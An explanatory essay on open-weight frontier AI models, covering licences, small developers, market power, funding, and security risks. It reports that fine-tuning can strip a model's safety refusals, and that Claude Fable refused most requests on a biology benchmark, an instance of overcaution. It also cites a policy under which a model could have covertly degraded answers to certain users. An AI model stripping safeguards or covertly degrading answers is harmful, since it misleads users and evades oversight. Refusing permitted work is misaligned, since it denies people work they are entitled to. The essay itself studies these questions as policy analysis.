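# Open-weight frontier AI models, small developers, and the claim that open science makes societies healthier

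## What open-weight models are and what the claim says

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China and Amazon and Nvidia in the United States release open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their most capable models but keep the weights private.

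Defenders of open release argue that societies with open science have historically fared better than closed ones. They say open weights extend that openness to AI by giving start-ups and university groups capabilities that a handful of companies would otherwise control. Critics reply that once a powerful capability has been released, nobody can recall it or monitor how people use it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and APIs

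To run a language model, software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In its simplest form, a layer computes y = f(Wx), where x is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, f is a fixed function and y is the list passed to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

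One model can write working code while another with the same layers produces random characters, because the values in W differ. Training sets those values. The developer's computers run the model over a vast body of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and shift each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. Running the finished model takes far less, and requires the weights, a description of the layers and a program that does the multiplications.

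A published model is therefore a file, sometimes a very large one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Both versions are too large for a consumer graphics card. Developers without the hardware can rent time on a copy that someone else runs.

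Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. A law firm might use a few thousand of its own contracts to teach a general model the firm's house style. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. It can also weaken or remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, because those refusals depend on the weights that fine-tuning changes.

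Users of a closed model never receive the file. Their software sends each request through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection to computers that the developer or a partner runs, and gets back the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 works this way, which leaves Anthropic in control of access to the model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under a second name, Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to enterprise customers of one security product. It has also undertaken not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, which implies that it may do so afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who runs it with fewer safeguards and cannot withdraw it.

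### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

Developers of fully open models publish the training data, training code and documentation as well as the weights. In his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a current example, a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released in full. He does not name it, but the description fits Apertus, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

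People commonly use "open source" for everything from that Swiss model to a bare file of weights under a restrictive licence. In a talk printed as the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), a researcher who studies how developers use the term told the audience that asking them what "open AI" means would probably bring a dozen different answers. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a counterpart for AI in October 2024.

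Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, the Open Source Initiative reserves the term for systems that anyone may use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify, and share with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little to a person who lacks the materials, so the developer must also publish three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
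- "data information", a description of the training data full enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and the Open Source Initiative reports the results in a page of answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Five models passed, including OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and the Grok model from Elon Musk's company failed because of missing components, incompatible licences or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not issue certifications.

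Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence alone keeps it from being open source in the Initiative's sense, because some users must ask permission. The licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two conditions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the largest products must display the model's name. Few small developers will ever meet either threshold.

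Such conditions are less common than one might expect. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) cites figures from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, showing that over 80 per cent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences. Missing information about data is the more common obstacle. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information the Initiative requires.

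People disagree about how much training data a developer should have to publish. Some in the open-source movement argue that nobody can reproduce a model or check it for security without all of the data. The Initiative replies that copyright and privacy laws often let developers train on data they may not share, so requiring full disclosure would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine. It therefore asks developers to share what they legally can, say where others can find or buy the rest, and describe unshareable data in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble the same kind of dataset from its own patients. A researcher who has only a description can build something similar but cannot check whether a given exam question was in the training set. Fully open models, which make the data itself available, go beyond what the definition requires.

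The phrase "for any purpose" means that a model whose licence forbade weapons work would not count as open source. The Initiative regards the safe use of AI as a separate discussion, which includes government regulation.

### The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag at about three months. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its own Nemotron family, according to CNBC reporting cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The other prominent families, Alibaba's Qwen,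 DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM, are Chinese. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone, according to Hugging Face figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Rankings depend on the benchmark. On Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' working sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, IT之家 reported.

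### What small developers want from a model

A small developer is a start-up, university group, non-profit or individual that builds with AI but cannot afford to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems as a developer, so the term includes those that never train a model from scratch.

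An API often serves small developers who only want to use a model, unless they have no internet connection or cannot send their data off-site. Krikorian mentions East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Larger firms have similar worries about data. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*, Amazon built Ergo for businesses that want to stop sending their prompts to a model vendor.

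Other developers need to adapt a model for tasks that no large company finds worthwhile. Some closed providers offer fine-tuning through their APIs, but on their own terms. A developer who has the weights can change any part of the model and keep the result. Language is the usual example, and Krikorian cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so one of the examples Mozilla uses to promote open AI depends on data that is deliberately not open to everyone.

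Finally, researchers may want to study a model. Weights let them trace the computation inside it and repeat an experiment on a copy that will not change, but finding out where a behaviour came from also takes the training data and code. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, endorsing the Initiative's definition because it supports independent researchers. She had a stake in the definition, since her group made one of the few models that met it, but the point about researchers' needs still holds.

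### The claim

The claim is that open scientific ecosystems have gone together with healthy societies, so open weights will make societies healthier too. Advocates make similar arguments in their own documents. The preamble to the Open Source AI Definition says that with open-source software, "massive benefits accrue to everyone" once the barriers to using and sharing it fall, and concludes that society needs at least the same freedoms for AI. Krikorian draws an analogy with the web, which one company tried to control until an open community prevented it. He sees the same contest happening again over AI.

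"Healthy" is too vague to test as it stands. Three outcomes give it content that someone could check.

*Growth of knowledge* means that more people make discoveries and that others confirm and extend them. The sign that is easiest to count is follow-on innovation, meaning research or products that build on an earlier discovery.

Prices, wages and the number of new firms that survive are better measures of *widely shared prosperity* than total income, which can grow while a few firms take the gains.

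Power should be dispersed enough to be held to account, so that no company or government can act on a large scale unless others can find out, object and make it stop. Signs of this include how many independent suppliers there are, how easy it is to switch between them, and how much access outside researchers, courts and journalists have.

Misuse counts against all three. Fraud and cyberattacks destroy wealth, for instance, and a catastrophe could set back all three. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remains limited, so the damage from misuse is hard to estimate.

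The outcomes need not occur together, since knowledge could grow while power still concentrates. For example, a free model might speed up research everywhere while its users pay a big cloud company to run it. UA.News reports that Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, sees something like this in the recent American releases, where open models may steer work towards the cloud services and hardware of the companies that publish them.

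The claim also has two parts, and either could be false even if the other is true. The historical part is that open science helped make societies healthy. But countries with open science have usually had other advantages, such as wealth and independent courts, that may explain their health. Causation may also run the other way, with wealth and tolerance making open science possible.

The other half of the claim applies this lesson to AI, but the comparison is imperfect in several ways. A scientific paper explains the method behind a result so that readers can check it, whereas a file of weights provides the result and leaves out most of the method. By that standard, fully open models are closest to open science, yet the argument is mostly about open-weight frontier models, which are released without their training data. Using a paper also takes skill, while a capable model supplies some of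 that skill to well-meaning and malicious users alike. Finally, a paper's readers can often run the next experiment themselves, but a small developer cannot train the next Kimi and depends on Moonshot to keep publishing its models. This dependence is a real risk. According to TecAdmin, Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the basis for many others, released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 through an API only.

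Open weights might still do a great deal of good for reasons unrelated to the history of science, and direct evidence from AI could show that they do.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

In a controlled test, researchers decide who gets to use a model. They might give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and set everyone the same task. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce comes from the model. Such tests are usually short and narrow, and success in the laboratory may not carry over to the real world.

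A natural experiment relies on an outside event that changes one factor for some people and not for others. For example, a company might withdraw its model from one country but keep selling it in a neighboring one. If software firms in the two countries had been developing similarly before the withdrawal, a sudden divergence afterward gives an estimate of the value of access to the model. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the firms had been developing similarly, and it applies only to that time and place.

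An observational study compares people, firms or countries as they are. It can cover whole societies over centuries, which the other methods rarely can, but it can't easily separate the effects of openness from the effects of other things that tend to accompany it. Because nobody can randomly assign open science to some countries and withhold it from others, evidence for the historical half of the claim must come from observational studies and natural experiments. Controlled tests are mainly useful for measuring what a particular model enables particular people to do.

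## Why openness might help science and spread power

The case for open weights draws on a theory of science that sociologists and economists developed between the 1940s and the 1990s, and on an argument about power that starts from what a supplier can do to customers who have no alternative.

### Findings as common property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described the rules scientists hold one another to. One rule, which he called "communism", meaning only common ownership, is that a finding belongs to the whole community. A physicist who discovers a law may see it named after her, but she has no say over who uses it. Merton thought scientists quarrel so much over who came first because recognition is the only property they get in their discoveries. The supporters of Newton and Leibniz, for example, fought over who had invented the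 calculus. The rule also carries a duty to publish, since nobody can recognise a discovery they have never heard of. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist, was admired for his talent but drew some disapproval for keeping important results to himself.

Merton inferred these rules from what scientists wrote and from their indignation when somebody broke them, so he was describing an ideal more than how scientists behaved. He provisionally assumed that democracy gives science room to develop, but he also listed monarchs who had backed scientific academies, from Charles II to Peter the Great. On that assumption a healthy society helps science, but the claim about open weights also requires open science to make society healthier.

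In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) explains how shared findings could speed up research that nobody directs. He imagines a team hurrying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces equally among the helpers fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If each helper works alone on a complete set, the team does little better than one good worker would. The team speeds up only when everyone works on the same puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever one helper fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. A director who assigned every move would limit the team to what one person could think of.

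In Polanyi's account, scientists coordinate their work through publication. Each reads what others have found and picks a problem that suits her abilities. He compared published results to market prices, which let buyers and sellers adjust to one another without a planner. If scientists could not see each other's results, they would soon run out of problems worth solving.

Polanyi expected referees to turn away implausible work, and he thought physicists had lost nothing by ignoring a 1947 paper in which Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms transferred surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Developers who download open models have no such referees, and they learn what is worth building on from benchmark scores and from trying it themselves.

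Nathan Lambert, who used to work on the Olmo models, gives a recent example of Polanyi's process in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Gated Delta Networks, a design that lets a model process long texts with fewer computing resources, appeared in late 2024 and owed much to university research. Moonshot built a similar design into Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba adopted a related one for Qwen. Within two years, an academic idea had reached models close to the frontier. The idea spread through published papers, and releasing the models' weights was a separate decision.

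Merton and Polanyi say less about why a selfish person would publish, a question the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David took up in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). They argued that university scientists and company researchers may use identical methods but are rewarded under different rules. A university scientist builds the reputation that brings jobs and grants by being first to a discovery, and coming second earns very little. She can only prove that she was first by publishing, so even a purely ambitious scientist has a reason to share her findings. A company makes money from a discovery for as long as its competitors cannot use it, so it has reason to keep the finding secret or patent it.

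When credit goes to whoever publishes first, competing scientists tend to hide their progress until they are ready to publish. Recognition also doesn't fund laboratories, so open science needs governments, universities or charities to pay salaries whether or not scientists make a discovery.

On this reasoning, companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba will publish weights only while it suits their business. Lambert thinks the Chinese developers first released models openly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, particularly from developers around San Francisco. Such motives can change quickly. According to *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, in Ben Thompson's business newsletter Stratechery, Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models early in 2026 and promised in July to resume. It then kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

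### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory produces a result that twenty research groups could build on. Each group has a different idea, and each idea has a 10 per cent chance of working. If all twenty can use the result, they can expect two successes. The chance that at least one idea works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

Now suppose that one owner decides who may use the result and admits four groups. The expected number of successes falls to 0.4, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. An owner with good judgement might pick four groups with a 20 per cent chance each, which would raise the chance of at least one success to 59 per cent. To get back to 88 per cent, the owner would have to find four ideas with a 41 per cent chance each, about four times the average, and few people can judge untested ideas that well.

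The gap widens when discoveries build on one another. Suppose every success gives each group with access one new idea to try, again with a 10 per cent chance of success. Twenty groups can expect 2 successes in the first round, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, for a total of 14. Four groups can expect 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.064, for a total of about 0.6.

The result depends on the groups having different ideas. If all twenty had the same idea, they would succeed or fail together, and open access would achieve no more than admitting a single group. The result also depends on the owner turning groups away. If the owner sold cheap access to all twenty, no discoveries would be lost, and developers of closed models sell API access widely.

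The example therefore applies to research that the owner forbids, prices out or cannot support through an API. Thompson points out that the leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train rival models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that Claude Fable refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology. Anthropic restricts biology for safety reasons, but the restriction also stops biologists with harmless ideas.

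### The power to leave

Open-weight models may limit an AI supplier's power by giving its customers an alternative. Suppose an AI service is worth $300,000 a year to a small firm. If only one company sells it, the firm will pay anything up to that amount. Now suppose the firm could run an open-weight model for $60,000 a year, after spending $20,000 once to switch. If the two models did the job equally well, the closed supplier could charge no more than $80,000 in the first year without giving the firm a reason to switch. The firm would therefore benefit from the open model even if it never used it. If the open model were worse, the supplier could add the value of the difference to its price.

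Customers do switch models. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). People who use such a marketplace probably shop around more than most customers.

If a model's weights are open, customers can change hosts and keep the model, along with any fine-tuning they have paid for. A second closed model would also give them an alternative, but they would have to switch models to use it. Soon after Moonshot published K3's weights, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most charging the same price for input.

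A supplier also has less power to impose rules on customers who can leave. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, worries about a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the approval of a few companies to do advanced work. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he cites an Anthropic policy that could have secretly made some answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Complaints were enough in this case, though a company has more reason to listen to customers who can go elsewhere.

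Being able to switch to an open-weight model also lets people escape a supplier's good rules, such as a ban on writing malware. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release.

The last step in the argument is that many independent builders are harder to capture than a few. If a government wants every AI supplier to suppress criticism of it, and each supplier has an even chance of giving in, the chance that all of them give in is one in eight with three suppliers and less than one in a million with twenty. But this assumes that the suppliers are independent. Twenty firms that adapt the same Qwen model start with whatever Alibaba trained into it, and a bias that none of them notices will appear in all twenty products.

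### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and published on Microsoft's website, makes much of the same argument to American policymakers. More than 200 companies and other organisations have signed it. The signatories say open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider, and they warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

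They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They appeal to the success of open-source software but give no figures for the benefits they expect from open weights. They ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the government to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

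Many of the letter's signers would profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers. When models become cheap and plentiful, people run more of them and need more chips and rented computers. Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed when Axios reported on the letter. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since both signed within days even though most of what they sell is closed.

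Konwinski also has a stake. Databricks and Perplexity both signed, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected Databricks to offer Kimi K3 to its customers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

These interests don't make the argument about competition wrong. They may help explain why the signatories ask for more access to computing, which many of them sell, but don't propose limiting the power of chip or cloud companies.

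### Who pays for the next model

If anyone can copy a model, its developer may not earn enough to train another. Suppose that in the worked example the original result costs $30 million to produce, each test of an idea costs $1 million and each success is worth $100 million. With open access, the first round brings two successes, together worth $200 million. After subtracting $20 million for the tests and $30 million for the original result, society gains $150 million, but the laboratory that spent the $30 million receives nothing.

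With four groups, the expected benefit is $40 million and the tests cost $4 million. The owner can charge the groups up to the remaining $36 million, which covers its $30 million cost and leaves society with a gain of $6 million. If a government or charity pays for the original result, open access is far better. If nobody does, charging for access is better, because otherwise the result would never exist. The owner could also recover the full cost without losing any discoveries by charging all twenty groups $1.5 million each, but only if nobody else gives away something just as good.

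Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the real-world version of this objection after Kimi K3 appeared. In a 17 July post, copied by onusoz (2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI. Several weeks earlier, in an essay about government delays to model releases, he had written that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

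A shorter capability lag worries the companies that pay for frontier training because it gives them less time to recover their costs before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose a hypothetical model costs $2 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until another model matches it. It pays for itself in four months. If an open-weight model matches it after six months, the developer has made $1 billion. If that happens after three months, which is roughly Raschka's estimate of the current lag, the developer is still $500 million short and has to recover the rest while competing with a free model.

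Lambert, whose organisation Interconnects AI signed the July letter, accepts Ball's economic argument but does not think the result is bad. He expects open models to cut closed developers' profits, make it harder for them to raise money and slow the arrival of the most powerful systems, though he doubts this will ruin OpenAI or Anthropic. He also expects more businesses to use AI and society to have more time to deal with the problems that new capabilities bring. He considers the outcome a net gain. This view contradicts part of the simpler promise that openness speeds everything up, because frontier development would slow.

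Thompson doubts that the closed developers will lose so much. He argues that free weights remove the cost of research, but every answer still costs money to produce. In his example, three suppliers sell an identical product, and each can make ten units. A unit costs supplier A $10 to make, B $15 and C $20. Customers want 25 units at $20, so all three sell at that price. A makes a profit of $100, B makes $50 and C makes nothing. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to be in A's position, because they have months to make each new level of capability cheaper to run before anyone else reaches it.

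The example shows that the cheapest supplier can earn a margin, but not that the margin will pay for research. If A had spent $120 developing the product, it would still lose $20, while a rival with the same running costs and a free copy of the design would keep the whole $100. Thompson forecasts that sales will grow faster than training costs and make up the difference, which may turn out to be right.

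Developers of open models also have income. Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access after others start hosting its models, as Chan points out, and the hosts supply computing power that Moonshot lacks. The licence condition for large hosting companies, which applies to both K3 and K3.1 Pro, makes the current model a little less free but can help pay for the next one.

A blogger replying to Ball in *Open-source communism* compares weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft give away without having trouble raising money. But a programming language costs far less to create than a frontier model, whose full cost Konwinski puts in the billions. Mowshowitz considers a similar comparison with Android, Google's free operating system for phones, and doubts that giving models away is financially viable at current levels of investment. He thinks open models help AI spread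 and help other developers catch up, but reduce the reward for being first. He thinks this reduction would probably matter most if every frontier model had to be open.

Ball expects governments to end up paying. He says that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. He calls the likely outcome "full AI communism". But he also warned in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, an essay from the time of Meta's Llama 3.1, that eliminating frontier open-source models would leave the technology exclusively to the world's largest corporations.

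### Who owns the computers

Open weights may not keep power away from those corporations either, because someone has to own the machines that run the models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) reports that running the full version of Kimi K3 requires a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars. Semafor concluded that K3 was good news for Nvidia's shareholders.

*Open (for Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, argues that open models let outsiders examine, reuse and extend the technology, but that this is not enough to loosen the large companies' hold on computing power, data and the tools that developers use. It criticizes people for applying the promises of open-source software to AI, which depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).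 A company may even strengthen its position by giving a tool away, since outsiders then improve it at their own expense and build products that fit its systems.

Some supporters of openness concede part of this. An essay published by Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues for open-source AI as a way to decentralise power, but acknowledges that most customers pay one of several AI providers and, through them, an even smaller set of cloud companies. This changes the calculation about capture. If twenty independent builders all rent computers from the same three cloud companies, a government that wants to silence them needs to win over only those three, and its chance of success rises from less than one in a million to one in eight.

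It helps somewhat that a customer can move an open model from one cloud to another, or run a small enough model on its own machine, where no cloud company can switch it off. But nobody can train a frontier model on a customer's own machine. Companies also gain power from owning the product people are used to. Thompson notes that programmers tend to stay with whichever coding tool they start with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so an equally good free model may not persuade them to switch.

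Konwinski proposes a research commons, an institution that would have frontier-scale computing, public and charitable funding, and researchers from many universities and companies. He says he does not want openness regardless of the consequences, and he admits that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He hopes having less money would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook.

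Public money on that scale brings back Ball's worry about the state. Polanyi thought science would progress equally well with government or private money, and with few funders or many, as long as scientists' own judgement of merit guided each grant. But if scientists depend on one national data centre, its operator can turn away a project that other scientists think worth pursuing.

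## Why open release of powerful models might do harm

Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer take the model back, see what people do with it, or keep its safeguards in place. This hardly matters for a weak model, so the security argument against open weights concerns models good enough to help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus.

### What a developer gives up

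A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot undo a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the websites hosting the weights can stop offering them for download. People who already have copies can still keep them and pass them on through file-sharing networks.

The developer of an open-weight model could arrange some monitoring with companies that host it for others, since they know which model they are running. But nobody monitors a model that runs on a user's own machine. Retraining can also remove the safeguards in the weights, sometimes by accident, and whoever retrains the model can share the altered version.

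Flaws are also harder to fix in open models. A closed developer can update the model for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope people install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept all of this, although some of them work for Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. The others work for Concordia AI, an AI safety group. They conclude that open releases need a wider margin of safety. A worrying test result should delay an open release even if a closed developer could accept it because monitoring and restricted access would catch some of the misuse. They also expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, since the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain.

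Keeping a model closed only partly protects against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes strip the safeguards from closed models too, if the developer sells fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model also can't easily tell whether a customer hunting for software flaws is a criminal or a security tester, but if it later finds out that the customer is a criminal, it can still cut off their access.

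### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered what would happen if AI developers freely published their code, algorithms and insights. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

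If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more teams reach the front at about the same time. Bostrom imagines that making the system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A team with a year's lead can stop to do that work and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead would lose its place by stopping, perhaps to a less careful rival. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

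Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will proceed without safeguards. If each of twenty teams has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will, by the same calculation as for the twenty research groups.

Bostrom also thought openness could make AI safer. Outsiders can correct a team's wishful thinking. He expected this bias to be worse about safety than about performance, because a team gets constant feedback on how well its system works but much less on how safe it is. He also argued that developers have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even if another developer wins the race, and that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains of advanced AI for itself. But he warned that if a developer can stop being open when the stakes rise, its openness today doesn't guarantee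 that it will share later. Alibaba's changes of policy on Qwen show how easily a company can stop.

Bostrom's argument about races applies only partly to open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and develop further. Today someone who downloads a frontier model can use it but lacks the computing power to train its successor. Publishing the training methods would help competitors catch up more than publishing the finished model does. Free models may still make a leading company reluctant to pause, because they reduce its income. If Lambert is right that they will also slow investment at the frontier, there would be more time for safety work, whereas Bostrom feared there would be less.

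### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main illustration is a world of "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If physics had allowed people to make one from glass, metal and a battery, a clever student could have destroyed a city. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but other scientists would have rediscovered the method eventually.

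The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- the world has no dependable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate;
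- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

Because people's motives vary, the danger of an attack grows with the number of people who can build a weapon. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be about one in 10,000 with 100 such people and 63 per cent with a million. A model that supplies missing skills increases the number of people who can build the weapon.

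The damage from a single attack matters as much as the number of possible attackers. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would devastate the world.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers stopping research unrealistic and ruinous. One of his narrower proposals is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Selling access to a model through an API is similar, because customers can use the model without having its weights.

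Bostrom thinks general protection would take much more, namely constant surveillance of everyone in the world, possibly starting before the dangerous technology exists. Whoever ran that surveillance would have far more power than any AI company has today, so his hypothesis alone doesn't settle whether restricting a technology makes a society healthier. But it does undermine the assumption that openness must be safe because past inventions have worked out well.

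### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The same discovery can help both a burglar and a locksmith. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) assesses which of them gains more from publication by considering what each would have known and could have done without it.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have made the discovery themselves, or to those who could not use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In an AI release, scientific insights are most useful to experts who had nearly reached them, while weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

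Publishing a discovery helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, enough people work on a remedy, a good remedy exists and they can distribute it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the publication. Security researchers therefore have good reason to publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

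In biology, knowing how to make a virus doesn't guarantee a defence against it. Scientists have found no vaccine for HIV, for example. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

Fixes can also be slow where the science is simple. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Owners could protect themselves only by giving up master keys and changing the locks by hand. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

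Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. They described criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people trust a familiar voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fakes would help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that after their detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch.

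They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out all other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so a release that helped attackers could still be worthwhile.

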